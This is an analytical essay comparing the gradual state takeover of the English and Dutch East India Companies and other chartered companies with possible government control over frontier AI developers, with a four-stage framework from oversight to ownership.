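# Whether states could absorb frontier AI companies as gradually as they absorbed the chartered trading companies

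## What absorption by the state means

A chartered company was a trading company created by a state charter, which gave it exclusive rights to some branch of trade and often powers of government abroad. The two most important were the English East India Company, founded in 1600, and the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602. Investors owned both, and boards of directors ran them for profit. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, list the companies' rights to found colonies, run civil and criminal courts, mint coin, collect taxes, keep armed forces, and make war and peace with non-European rulers. Governments of the time had little money and little reach across oceans, so granting a monopoly was the cheapest way to get private investors to carry the risk.

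The companies used these powers on a large scale. The historian William Dalrymple, in a New York Times essay of August 2026 that DT Next reprinted as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, puts the English company's army in 1803 at about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of the standing British Army. A one-way voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), so the home government could not have supervised such an army closely. Historians call a chartered company that also ruled, taxed and made war a company-state, a term that a review in Connections credits to Philip Stern. A company-state also had to be independent of the crown. The Portuguese crown put up 80 percent of the capital for its Asian enterprise, as Marcuzzi and Terzi note in *Outsourcing the final frontier*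 (2026), and Phillips and Sharman do not count such royal ventures as company-states.

Frontier AI developers are the very few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leaders and finds that they had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. No government chartered them, they have no territory, tax no one and command no soldiers, and their head offices are within easy reach of American courts. Their public functions are therefore harder to list than those of a company-state. The obvious candidates are decisions by private firms that affect everybody: whether to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen, who may use it, and on what terms an army may have it.

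Most writers who compare the two kinds of company do so as a warning, but they propose different remedies. Dalrymple, discussing large technology companies in general, wants legislation and concludes from the British case that "States can master corporations." Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind directly with the East India Company in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) and wants governments to limit their power now. The political scientist Allison Stanger drew the parallel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025 and returned to it in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026). Stanger proposes a federation of small AI systems under libraries and other local bodies rather than state control, because a rulebook in the hands of a security agency would also concentrate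 power. Marcuzzi and Terzi write chiefly about the rocket company SpaceX and say only that the same logic may extend to AI. *The Invisible Charter*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that countries that use American models without being able to audit, copy or refuse them are in roughly the position the Indian states were once in.

Nearly all of this concerns how companies gain power, and Dalrymple gives by far the most room to how a state took it back. Stanger's 2025 essay, in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, claims that "centuries of drift have been compressed into months." The evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests, because the modern half of the parallel, as the Berkman Klein Center summarizes the essay, is the rapid spread of the Department of Government Efficiency, an office that the president set up inside the government, and not the growth of an AI developer.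 The likeness in power is also open to doubt. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) concedes that today's technology companies may lack the East India Company's economic and military weight, but argues that their cultural and political influence is greater. These problems don't rule out using the comparison for the narrower purpose of asking how a state takes decisions out of a company's hands, but the answer cannot rest on the resemblance alone.

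### Oversight, control and ownership

"Taking over" a company can mean at least three things. Oversight is the state's right to see what a company does and to be told of its decisions. Control is the state's power to make or overrule the company's main decisions, whoever owns it. Ownership is legal title to the shares or assets, which may come with or without control. Oversight is easiest to tell from control when ministers and directors disagree. If the directors can lawfully go ahead despite the ministers' objections, the state has oversight at most.

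American AI developers in 2026 fit that description. Stanger describes an executive order of June 2, 2026 that set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Officials see the model, but the developer still decides what to do with it. This is slightly less than oversight, since the government has no right to the access. The companies still make large decisions. In April, before the order, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and instead offered it to some 50 vetted partners. Early access would still have left that decision with Anthropic. Stanger allows that the decision may have been responsible, but objects that a single firm made it alone.

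The English East India Company after 1784 is the opposite case. An act of that year let ministers alter the orders on war and government that the directors sent to India. The shareholders still owned the company, elected its directors and drew dividends, so the state had gained control without ownership. The chronology in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening* groups 1784 with the rescue of 1773 under "increased oversight", which is fair as a summary but obscures the important change, that ministers could now rewrite orders rather than only read them.

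Ownership can also come without the other two. In August 2025 the United States government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, enough to become its largest shareholder. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, and said the government would vote with the board apart from limited exceptions. One exception, which SiliconANGLE (2025) found in Intel's regulatory filing, covers business moves that would limit Intel's ability to keep to the terms of the investment. As a shareholder, then, the state can neither demand information from the company nor overrule it. The Senate Banking Committee published a letter to the Commerce Department complaining that the government "has no voice in how the company is run."

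The Intel case also shows a weakness in legal definitions of this kind. *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to court documents, the Commerce Department told Intel that the deal for the stake was not a negotiation. A government that can press a company into handing over a tenth of its shares has some power over it that does not come from owning them. Such pressure is hard to measure, and it lasts only as long as the official applying it is willing and able to continue. It counts as control in this report only where the company no longer has a practical way to refuse.

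Absorption here means the transfer of final decision-making power over a company's public functions to the state, whether or not ownership passes too. The definition emphasizes control because control is what changed hands in the historical cases. The British government took over the administration of India in 1858, yet the East India Company survived as a legal body until 1874. The Hudson's Bay Company, which had governed a vast territory in what is now Canada, is a clearer example. Phillips and Sharman recount that the British government bought out its sovereign rights, and that by 1870 it was an ordinary commercial company. The state had taken over the government of the territory but left the business to its owners. Soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over companies that remain privately owned, can have the same result, and some writers hold that it has already begun among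 American AI developers.

### Four stages

The distance between an independent company and a state enterprise divides into four stages:

1. The state sees. The company has to report its decisions and open its records or systems to officials, and it goes on deciding for itself.
2. The state can forbid. Officials can stop a war, a merger or the release of a product, but they cannot make the company do something it has not proposed.
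3. The state directs. Officials can order the company to act against its own judgment, and the order stands.
4. The state owns. Legal title to the shares or assets passes to the state.

Control begins at the second stage, and absorption is complete at the third. The fourth determines who receives the profits and who bears the losses. It may make control more secure, but the state can make the final decisions without it. China's treatment of Ant Group, a financial company linked to the retailer Alibaba, shows a state moving from the second stage to the third without buying anything. According to Dalrymple, the authorities stopped the company's stock market flotation two days before trading was due to start in 2020, after its co-founder had criticized the regulators. They then forced the company to restructure.

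A government with a veto over an AI developer's releases can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it cannot direct the company to build a safer one or share what it has. Cotra raises the possibility that a leading developer might keep its most advanced AI for internal use and sell it to no one, including the government, in which case the veto would not apply. Cotra proposes requiring developers to sell outsiders any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both. These rules would bind companies that otherwise run themselves, which is well short of absorption. Anyone who thinks such rules would suffice has little reason to want the later stages.

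States need not go through the stages in order. The American government partly reached the fourth stage at Intel without going through the first three. A company can also be at different stages in different activities. After 1784, ministers could direct the East India Company's wars while the directors still ran its trade. It makes sense to assess an AI developer's training, internal use, release and military supply separately, because a state might direct military supply long before it could forbid any part of training.

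### Two measures of "gradual"

A process can be gradual because it has many steps or because it takes a long time. The British case had both, which makes them easy to confuse. Dalrymple counts three parliamentary interventions over 85 years. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening* lists four dates for the same period: 1773, 1784, 1833 (when the company ceased to trade), and 1858. The number of steps depends on what counts as a step, while the total time is less open to interpretation once the first and last measures are fixed.

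The two measures of gradualness, the number of steps and the time they take, can also vary independently. Four steps six months apart would take a year and a half, matching the British takeover in number of steps but happening more than fifty times faster. A single seizure has only one step, however long a government spends preparing it.

Absorbing a company in steps gives officials time to learn the business before they have to answer for it, and a chance to repair a bad measure before adding another. The total time also matters, because the thing the state is trying to control may change along the way. This was a modest problem with the East India Company, because the powers Britain took over in 1858, over taxes, courts and soldiers, were of the same kind as those the company had held in 1773. An AI developer's models, however, could differ in kind between the first measure and the last.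 Cotra argues that if AI begins to speed up AI research greatly, a lead of a few months, which now matters little, could leave one company with systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Much depends on how fast such a feedback loop would run.

States also tend to start late. Marcuzzi and Terzi find from the history of the chartered companies that once a state depends on a dominant company, it usually doesn't pursue reform until there is a crisis. They attribute the delay to rivalry between states, since governments fear falling behind if they restrain their own champions. If that pattern holds for AI, states will take the first step only after something has gone wrong, which leaves them less time than the whole period of AI development. A process of many steps that begins so late may not finish before AI capabilities have changed what is at stake.

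## How Britain took over the East India Company

The British state claimed a share of the East India Company's money several years before it claimed any say in its decisions. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighboring provinces. The shareholders expected a fortune and, over the directors' objections, raised their dividend from 6 to 10 percent in 1766 and to 12.5 percent in 1767. *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922), a survey of Parliament's laws on India by a former clerk of the House of Commons, names two other causes of alarm in London. Company men were coming home with enormous private fortunes, and lawyers doubted whether a trading company could acquire territory for itself.

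Parliament opened an inquiry in November 1766 and passed five acts in 1767. One capped the dividend at 10 percent. Two others let the Company keep its territory and revenues for two years in return for paying the Treasury £400,000 a year. Ministers gained no say over how the Company governed Bengal, and the acts, as Ilbert describes them, did not require the Company to report. Apart from the dividend cap, which was a narrow power to forbid, the state had not yet reached the first of the four stages.

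A second agreement in 1769 continued the payments for five years. Both agreements were based on the belief that the Company was making huge profits, which Ilbert calls "entirely false." The Company's employees were getting rich while the Company owed more than £6 million, kept an army of about 30,000 men and paid about £1 million a year to Indian rulers. Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated the Company's forces in the south and dictated peace in 1769. A famine in 1770 killed more than a third of the people of Bengal. The directors kept declaring dividends of 12 percent and more.

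### The rescue of 1773

In July 1772 the directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they needed for the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the Company. Banglapedia's *Board of Control* lists famine, corruption and the collapse of Bengal's economy among Parliament's reasons for stepping in, but ranks the near-bankruptcy above them. The timing supports that ranking, because the corruption had been notorious since the 1760s and the famine was two years old, yet neither had led to a law on how the Company should govern.

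Parliament passed two main acts in 1773. Under the first, it lent the Company £1.4 million (£1.5 million in some sources) at 4 percent interest and suspended the Company's annual payment to the Treasury. In return, the Company had to submit its accounts every six months and limit its dividend to 6 percent until it had repaid the loan.

The second was the Regulating Act. North introduced it on 18 May and the king assented on 21 June. It required the directors to copy anything about revenue in their letters from India to the Treasury, and anything about civil or military affairs to a secretary of state, within 14 days of receiving the letters. Parliament also named Warren Hastings governor-general of Bengal and appointed a council of four to serve with him for five years, after which the Company would choose their successors. The Crown set up a supreme court in Calcutta and appointed its judges.

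Most of this belongs to the first stage. Ministers could read the letters that came from India but could not control the replies. Foster (1917), in *The India Board (1784-1858)*, judges that the act made important changes in India and "left matters at home much as they were." Parliament went further by naming the first council, but this was a single instance of direction, and it worked badly. Three of the four councilors came out from England and usually outvoted Hastings, until a death in 1776 gave him the casting vote. The council and the new court also fought over which had the higher authority, until Parliament settled the matter in 1781, largely in the council's favor. Ilbert traces both quarrels to defects in the act, which Parliament had passed without any experience of governing such a territory.

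### Fox's bill and Pitt's act

When Parliament extended the Company's monopoly in 1781, it required the directors to send ministers copies of their outgoing orders on administrative matters, and to obey ministers' directions on war, peace and dealings with other powers. In law, this was already the third stage for foreign policy. Foster reports that people soon thought the arrangement ineffective. A likely reason is that the government still had no office to read the orders and write the directions.

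The weakness became obvious the next year, when two parliamentary committees harshly criticized the Company's rule. The House of Commons, which had no means of dismissing Hastings itself, called for his recall. The directors agreed in August 1782, but the shareholders overruled them. In October the directors withdrew the order, arguing that it was wrong to remove a governor-general in the middle of a war.

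In November 1783, Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, proposed a bill to replace the directors and the shareholders' meeting with seven commissioners, whom Parliament would name for the first four years. The commissioners would have governed the territories, handled the revenues, and appointed or dismissed everyone in the Company's service. Nine assistants, chosen from the largest shareholders, would have run the trade under them. The bill would have taken the state to the third stage in all the Company's business at once.

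Fox's bill passed the Commons by a large majority. The Lords rejected it after George III used his influence against it, and the king then dismissed the government. The most damaging objection was about patronage. Opponents said the bill would let Fox's party fill thousands of valuable Company posts in India. They objected less to state control than to the people who would exercise it, as what followed shows. William Pitt, who had denounced the bill, became prime minister and within months carried an act that, according to Ilbert, rested on "the same substantial principle."

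Pitt's India Act became law on 13 August 1784. It set up a Board of Control, a committee of ministers and other senior politicians with power to "superintend, direct, and control" the civil and military government and the revenues of British India. Two other provisions closed the legal gaps that had kept Hastings in office. The Crown could now recall the governor-general or any other Company officeholder in India, and shareholders could no longer overturn a decision of the directors that the Board had approved.

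With this act the state reached the third stage in war, government and revenue. Pitt left trade and appointments to the directors, which made the act acceptable to them. Foster points out that the directors also benefited, because from then on ministers had to defend the government of India in Parliament instead of them.

### How the Board of Control worked

The Board had at most six members, all from the Privy Council, the monarch's formal body of advisers. The finance minister (the Chancellor of the Exchequer) and one of the secretaries of state sat on it by right. Three members made a quorum, and at first none were paid. In 1784 the Board had a staff of eleven, including two messengers, an office-keeper and a cleaner. In practice, Henry Dundas, a close ally of Pitt, ran it. He chaired 33 of the 34 meetings in the first half of 1785 and stayed in charge until 1801.

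The Board governed through the Company's dispatches to India. Except on commercial business, the directors could not send a dispatch until the Board had approved it, and the Board could rewrite the text if it gave its reasons. It could also tell the directors to prepare a dispatch on any subject it chose. If they delayed, or if the matter was urgent or secret, the Board could send its own orders through a committee of three directors. The committee signed these orders in the Company's name and, when the Board required secrecy, kept them from the other directors. The power to rewrite and originate orders put the state at the third stage, whereas a veto alone would have put it at the second.

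The act gave the Board 14 days to return a draft, which was too short for ministers with other duties, so officials on both sides added an informal round. The Company's staff wrote a first version, the chairman of the directors approved it, and it went to the Board with the supporting papers as a "Previous Communication." The Board's officials and its president marked it up without a deadline. The chairman then decided which changes to accept, and the directors adopted a formal draft, which the Board could deal with quickly because it had already seen the substance. The practice continued to the end, even after Parliament lengthened the limit to two months in 1813.

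It is hard to establish how much the Board changed the directors' drafts. The Company's secretary told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that more than half of the informal drafts came back untouched, that most changes to the others affected little more than wording, and that the Board altered no more than 5 percent of formal drafts. These figures may mean that the Board interfered little, or equally that the directors had learned to write what it would pass. The Company was also trying at the time to persuade Parliament that it still had a useful part to play. Historians cannot easily check the secretary's account because most of the informal drafts no longer exist, although The National Archives catalogues 2,889 surviving volumes of the Board's records.

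When the Board and the directors disagreed openly, the directors lost. In 1788 Dundas sent four royal regiments to India and charged them to Indian revenues against the directors' wishes. Parliament passed an act confirming that the Board could do so, though it limited the number of troops and barred the Board from raising salaries without the consent of the directors and Parliament. Foster knows of only two later cases in which the directors kept refusing to sign a dispatch until a court ordered them to. One concerned an army supplier's claim for rice and ran from 1808 to 1816, and the other concerned a banking house's claims on an Indian prince in 1832.

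The directors kept the trade, the detailed work of administration and, above all, the patronage. The Board could soften a reprimand to a Company official, but it could not save him from dismissal. When the directors removed Lord William Bentinck as governor of Madras, the Board toned down their language but the removal stood. Appointments mattered more in India than in Britain because letters took so long that officials there made many decisions alone. At first, the Crown could influence appointments only by recalling officials. From 1813, the directors also needed its approval to fill the highest posts.

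Chandra (1932), in *The relations between the court of directors and the board of commissioners*, calls the system a "dyarchy", two bodies with overlapping jurisdiction, and finds few material changes in it before 1858. That is fair formally, but the Board itself went from a committee to a ministry under one minister. Its formal meetings stopped in 1816 without explanation, and by 1841 the president was the only commissioner whom the Crown appointed by name.

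The Company and its supervisors also had close financial ties. From 1793 Indian revenues paid for the Board's salaries and staff. After Dundas left office the Company gave him a pension of £2,000 a year, and after his death it voted £20,000 toward his debts. Foster describes the pension as thanks for Dundas's help in prolonging the Company's monopoly.

### The Company's claim to rule in its own right

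The directors believed some of these powers were not Parliament's to give or take away. In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening*, the political scientist Swati Srivastava used the records of all 16,740 directors' and shareholders' meetings between 1678 and 1795 to trace how the Company described its own authority. Few people used the word "sovereignty" consistently at the time, so she mainly traced what the Company said about its "rights".

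In the 17th century the Company's authority rested on delegation from the Crown. In 1684, in a case the Company had brought against an unlicensed trader, a court upheld its monopoly and ruled that it came from the king, though the judges added that long possession would in time create a right. After the conquest of Bengal, the Company began to speak as if it had acquired that right. It had defended its "rights, privileges, and inheritances" when it petitioned Parliament against a rival in 1698, but in its petition against North's plans it mentioned only rights. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" and mentioned no grant.

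Srivastava attributes the change to war. Each war ended in negotiations with Indian rulers or European rivals, in which the Company had to state what it ruled and by what title. The minutes offer some support for this, since discussions of sovereign rights between 1750 and 1775 cluster around peace agreements and the grant of the diwani, and peak in 1773.

That peak may also have a simpler explanation. In 1773 the Company was fighting a bill, and a company in that position will talk about its rights whatever it thinks about sovereignty. In its petition, it still appealed to the charter and the law of the land. The directors had written of becoming "a nation in India" as early as 1689, so the ambition was older than the conquest. The change of vocabulary is well documented, but whether it drove Parliament to act is less certain, since the empty treasury better explains the timing of the 1773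 measures.

In May 1773 the Commons resolved that all territory won by force or treaty belonged to the state, but Parliament did not put this into law until much later. The Company said it would rather go without the loan than accept the terms, but it accepted them. The Regulating Act then avoided the question of ownership. Ilbert notes that it defined the new government's authority only by reference to the powers the Company's officers already exercised. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening*, North did not want to disturb a monopoly that brought Indian wealth to Britain.

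The issue returned when the Commons impeached Hastings, whose trial before the House of Lords ran from 1788 to 1795. Hastings had argued that the Company's rights over the Indian state of Benares came from Mughal law, not from any British statute. Edmund Burke, for the prosecution, answered that the Company was at most a "subordinate sovereign power", and that no legitimate government could delegate absolute authority. The Lords acquitted Hastings. Parliament wrote Burke's view into law in the preamble to the 1813 charter act, which referred to the "undoubted sovereignty of the Crown" over the Company's territories. By then the directors had been taking ministers' orders for 29 years, so the legal doctrine came after the transfer of control.

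### The charter acts, 1793 to 1853

Parliament granted the Company's privileges for fixed terms, and from 1793 each term ran for 20 years. Every renewal gave ministers a chance to take more control over the Company, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

The government gained almost no new control over the Company when the charter was renewed in 1793. Dundas steered the renewal through Parliament when war with France had just begun and India's finances looked tolerable. The act extended the Company's monopoly and left the balance of power between the Board of Control and the directors much as it was. It also promised the Treasury £500,000 a year out of surplus revenue, but the surplus never appeared.

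The charter renewal of 1813 followed five years of inquiry. Wars of annexation under Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, had put the Company back into financial difficulty, and a Commons committee began work in 1808. Napoleon had closed European ports to British merchants, who wanted access to Asian ones. Parliament opened the India trade to them but left the Company its monopoly of tea and of trade with China. Opening the trade shifted power from the Company to its competitors, but the renewal also strengthened the state's control. The Board could now license people to live in India after the directors had refused them, and it supervised the college where the Company's future administrators had to train.

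In 1833, under a reforming government, Parliament ended the Company's remaining monopolies and told it to wind up its commercial business. The Company kept its territories for another 20 years, but in trust for the Crown. Foster observes that with the trade gone, practically everything the Company did fell under the Board. This completed the third stage, except for appointments. Shareholders received a fixed 10.5 percent a year from Indian revenues, a total of £630,000 annually. Parliament could buy them out at £200 for every £100 of stock, and the Company set aside £2 million to grow toward that price. Like lenders, the shareholders now had little to gain or lose from how well the Company governed.

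In 1853 Parliament took away the directors' power to choose civil servants for India. Applicants would now compete in examinations under rules made by the Board of Control. Parliament also cut the number of directors from 24 to 18, six of them appointed by the Crown. For the first time, it set no end date for the Company's rule, leaving the territories with the Company only until Parliament decided otherwise.

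Some witnesses had wanted the Crown to take over completely. Lord Ellenborough, a former governor-general, advised direct rule with a council of experts. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the Company, warned that a single minister for India would be "the most complete despotism that could possibly exist in a country like this." He argued that neither Parliament nor the public could effectively check such a minister, whereas the directors at least knew the subject. The government was weak and busy with other matters, and it settled for what Foster calls a makeshift.

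### Rebellion, transfer and dissolution

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled, and the uprising spread across northern India. Lord Palmerston's government introduced a bill for direct rule in February 1858. It won its second reading easily, but the government fell on an unrelated issue. The next government proposed a council partly elected by the citizens of Manchester and other large towns, a plan that Ilbert says "died of ridicule." A third bill became law on 2 August 1858, about 15 months after the rebellion began.

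The Crown now governed India in its own name, through a Secretary of State with a council of 15. It took over the Company's property and, with some trouble, its troops. The assets had now reached the fourth stage, but the shares had not. Much of the administration in London carried over. When the change took effect on 2 September, the Board's last president became the first Secretary of State. The directors elected seven members of the council, the Board's and the Company's staffs merged, and the new department worked in the Company's old headquarters until 1860.

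The shareholders kept receiving their dividend until an 1873 act provided for buying it out or converting it, which allowed the Company to be dissolved in 1874.

### Was the takeover gradual?

The table shows both the time to act, measured from the event that prompted a measure to the measure, and the time between steps. "By calendar" marks measures that came with the renewal of the Company's privileges or on another planned date, rather than in response to an event.

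| Measure | What prompted it | Stage reached | Time to act | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to the Treasury, 1767 | Grant of the diwani, August 1765 | None, apart from a dividend cap | About 2 years | – |
| Loan and Regulating Act, June 1773 | Cash shortage, July 1772 | First | 11 months | 6 years |
| Extension of the monopoly, 1781 | Renewal | Third on paper, for war and diplomacy | By calendar | 8 years |
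| Pitt's India Act, August 1784 | Refusal to recall Hastings, October 1782 | Third, for war, government and revenue | 22 months | 3 years |
| Charter act, 1793 | Renewal | No change | By calendar | 9 years |
| Charter act, 1813 | Renewal, pressure from merchants | Second, for the highest appointments | By calendar | 20 years |
| Charter act, 1833 | Renewal | Third, for all but appointments | By calendar | 20 years |
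| Charter act, 1853 | Renewal | Third, for appointments | By calendar | 20 years |
| Government of India Act, August 1858 | Rebellion, May 1857 | Fourth, for territory and property | 15 months (16 to the handover) | 5 years |
| Dissolution, 1874 | Planned buyout of the dividend | Fourth, for the shares | By calendar | 16 years |

Once ministers had decided they had to act, they moved about as fast as a modern legislature would. Their three responses to crises, in 1773, 1784 and 1858, took 11, 22 and about 15 months, a total of about four years out of the 86 between the cash shortage and the end of Company rule.

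The three crisis measures also produced most of the increase in state control. The first took the state to the first stage, the second took it to the third stage for the Company's main public functions, and the third gave it ownership of the Company's assets. The scheduled renewals mostly extended control to areas that Pitt had left alone, first trade and later appointments. The Company's monopolies ended and it lost its patronage without a disaster forcing either change, so the history was not just a series of abrupt responses. But ministers did not gain control of the government of India through gradual pressure alone.

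Ilbert and Foster describe the pace of government intervention before 1784 differently, and they count from different events. Ilbert generalizes that when a chartered company takes on large territories, the government is "soon compelled" to accept financial responsibility and exercise direct control. His evidence is the 19 years from the diwani to Pitt's act. Foster starts from the victory at Plassey in 1757, which put Bengal in the Company's power, and writes that the government then acted "only by slow degrees and with much hesitation." Clive had urged it to step in as early as 1759. Ministers gained the final decision on war, government and revenue just 11 years after Parliament passed the Regulating Act. The state then took another 74 years, until 1858, to deal with trade, appointments and the Company's remaining part in governing India.

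The figure of 11 years depends on officials in India obeying orders from London, and they often did not. Pitt's act declared schemes of conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation," but Wellesley began annexing territory 14 years later. He had no background in the Company's service and had sat on the Board of Control for four years before going out to govern. Ministers had taken over the directors' right to give orders, but those orders still took five months to reach India by sea.

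Britain could have taken over the Company faster. Fox's India Bill passed the Commons in 1783, but the Lords rejected it after the king intervened. The bill would have put trade, territory and appointments under commissioners chosen by Parliament all at once, 70 years before the directors lost their patronage.

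## The Dutch company, the short-lived companies and what set the pace

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) lost its independence much faster than its English rival. In 1780 its directors still ran it largely as they saw fit, but in March 1796 a state committee replaced them. The start of the takeover is harder to date than the end, because Dutch politicians had been involved in the company since its foundation.

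The Dutch Republic was a federation of seven provinces whose delegates met in the States General. In 1602 it pushed the Dutch companies competing for trade in Asia to merge, because it was at war with the king of Spain and Portugal and wanted one company strong enough to join the fight. The old companies became six local chambers. Amsterdam received half the business, Zeeland a quarter, and Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn and Enkhuizen a sixteenth each. A board of 17 directors from the chambers set policy. According to the historian F.S. Gaastra in the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, city mayors in Holland chose new directors from lists of three names. From 1647 a committee of the States General attended a review of the accounts every four years.

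The authorities mostly used this influence to get favors. After the States General subsidized the company in 1606, several provinces demanded seats on its boards to see where the money went, and got them in 1613 and 1614. When the charter came up for renewal, towns traded their support for more seats. In wartime, the States General sometimes asked the company for money or naval help. Hardly anyone in government questioned how the company behaved in Asia until the late 18th century.

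In 1749, patronage in the company moved from the cities to William IV, the stadtholder, a prince who held the highest office in the Republic, but the directors went on deciding about trade, war and territory. William became director-general at the suggestion of the principal shareholders. He and his son William V could now choose the directors, a choice the mayors had made before them, though they had to choose from lists drawn up by the directors and principal shareholders. On paper, the company's leadership had depended on the head of the executive for 47 years by the time the state took over, but neither prince took a direct interest in the management, and both sent a representative to the meetings.

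### War, debt and supervision

The VOC's margins had long been shrinking. Between 1640 and 1700 it spent 370 million guilders on ships, goods and money for Asia, and sold what came back for 577 million. Between 1700 and 1795 it spent 1,608 million and sold the goods it brought back for 1,633 million. Its Asian branch lost money year after year, so the company depended on its auctions at home.

War with England broke out in December 1780, and the auctions practically stopped. The British seized possessions overseas, homebound ships could not reach Dutch ports, and creditors called in their short-term advances. The chambers in Holland had to ask permission to suspend payments, which destroyed the company's credit. Only the Zeeland chamber, which had borrowed little from outsiders, did not need this protection.

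*Inventaris van de archieven van de Hollandse Staatscommissies* (Thomassen, 1985) reconstructs how the province of Holland then became the company's supervisor. Holland, which had more to lose than any other province, provided or guaranteed three quarters of the loans that kept the company afloat. In May 1782 it took all the company's goods and revenues as security. In June, about 18 months after the war began, it appointed a commission to check how the company spent the money. Holland could now see what the directors were doing and had a creditor's claim on the assets, but it could not give them orders.

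The commission also wanted to add members to the company's management, most of them chosen by Holland. The directors wanted no government interference, and Zeeland did not want Holland to become even more dominant. After four years of argument, Holland got six extra directors in the Amsterdam chamber, who were known as the Fifth Department. They were to supervise the management, especially of the Asian business, and report to Holland. The States General approved the plan in 1786 by the smallest possible majority, and Zeeland at first refused to carry it out.

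Party conflict weakened the new department further. The Patriots, who opposed the stadtholder, were the stronger party in Holland and made sure that the States General, rather than the prince, appointed the six directors. Prussian troops restored the prince's power in 1787, and the new majority saw the department as a way of taking away his influence. Thomassen finds that it had hardly functioned. Holland and Zeeland later agreed to reduce it to a committee that prepared reports for the central board.

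In 1788 the company asked for more money. Holland and Zeeland agreed to split the cost three to one and to supervise the company through a joint commission. They wanted the States General to approve the commission so that the directors, who held their charter from the whole Republic, would accept its authority. The delegates from Utrecht objected that the company would in effect become the property of two provinces, and offered those provinces only a right to information. The majority sided with Holland and Zeeland in May 1790, on condition that the commission would dissolve once the company had repaid its loans.

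The joint commission had four members from Holland and two from Zeeland. The directors had to consult it on all important matters and give it access to all their papers. It proposed changes to the administration, the trade and the government of the overseas possessions, largely borrowed from memoranda by a leading shareholder and three Amsterdam directors. It also changed the way the company sold its goods, despite strong protests from merchants. At the end of 1791, nine and a half years after Holland had begun to inspect the company, the two provinces gave the commissioners a limited power to direct it. Under certain conditions, they could work out savings at home and introduce them at once.

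Reform in Asia started later, and the company largely kept control of it. Two commissioners-general arrived in 1793 in Batavia (now Jakarta), the company's Asian capital. One had been the company's chief legal officer, and the two most senior officials in Batavia joined them.

French troops conquered the Republic in January 1795. The stadtholder fled to England and told the company's officials overseas to admit British forces, which helped Britain take over more than half of the Dutch territories in the East. At home, Dutch revolutionaries founded the Batavian Republic. Patriots replaced Holland's four members of the commission, and six more joined them later that year. The enlarged commission proposed removing the directors altogether.

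The States General agreed on 24 December 1795. According to Colenbrander's *Inventaris van de archieven van het Comité tot de Zaken*, the new Committee for East Indian Trade and Possessions took its oath on 16 February 1796 and started work on 1 March. It was fully subordinate to the National Assembly and had separate departments for defense, overseas administration, trade and finance. Colenbrander gives it 28 members, while the Nationaal Archief introduction gives it 21. In a single day, the state gained the final decision on everything the company did, from forts to tea auctions.

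### Why 1799 is the wrong date for the takeover

The Dutch state took control of the VOC almost four years before the usual date for the company's end, 31 December 1799. *The East Indies*, an encyclopedia article, states that the charter lapsed on that day and that the government then took over the possessions. But the States General had already removed the directors. When it did so, it also extended the charter, at first until the end of 1798, so the company continued to exist in law until 1799 while the state ran it.

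The Nationaal Archief introduction gives two dates for the charter's final expiry. According to its opening pages, the state revoked the charter on 1 January 1800, but a later passage gives an extension to 31 December 1800. The earlier date is almost certainly correct. It agrees with the encyclopedia to within a day, and it fits the later passage's account of how the committee and the council that succeeded it both fell back on the company's old rules because the charter had run out. Colenbrander records that the committee ceased to exist on 15 May 1800, so it could not have faced that problem if the charter had been valid until December. The "1800" in the later passage is probably a slip for 1799.

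The state supervised the company for ten years before taking it over, counting from the Fifth Department, or almost 14 counting from Holland's first commission. Britain's Board of Control, by comparison, lasted 74 years. The Dutch figures apply only to the Netherlands. In Batavia, the old officials accepted the new republic but resisted liberal reforms, and a thorough reorganization came only under Herman Willem Daendels, who became governor-general in 1808.

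### Companies that fell sooner

Most of the other chartered companies that governed territory lost it within a few years of the state's first serious intervention. The earliest was the Virginia Company, which founded the first lasting English colony in North America. Under its 1606 charter, a council chosen by the king governed the colony. A second charter gave that power to the company in 1609. In March 1622 warriors of the Powhatan confederacy killed about a quarter of the colonists. The company was already short of money, and its leading shareholders were feuding. King James I ordered an inquiry in 1623 and asked the company to give up its charter. The shareholders refused, so the king's lawyers challenged the charter in court. In May 1624 the judges declared it void, and the shareholders received nothing.

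In the 1880s European governments returned to the chartered company to claim colonies cheaply. The Imperial British East Africa Company, chartered in 1888, soon ran out of money, mainly because of the cost of holding Uganda. When it prepared to withdraw, the British government took over Uganda in 1893 and the rest of the territory in 1895. The German New Guinea Company lost money from the start. Imperial officials took over its administration in 1889, at the company's expense, and handed it back in 1892. The German state took over for good in 1899. This reversal does not fit the picture of a steady advance from one stage to the next.

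The Royal Niger Company, chartered in 1886, was profitable and governed much of what is now Nigeria, where France was advancing from the west and north. The British government did not want a trading company to handle a confrontation between two great powers, and it took over on 1 January 1900. The Hudson's Bay Company had governed its territory since 1670, mostly without trouble. By the 1860s politicians in Canada and London feared that the company could not stop the United States from taking the land. Phillips and Sharman credit the British government with buying out the company's rights, although the money came from the new Canadian federation.

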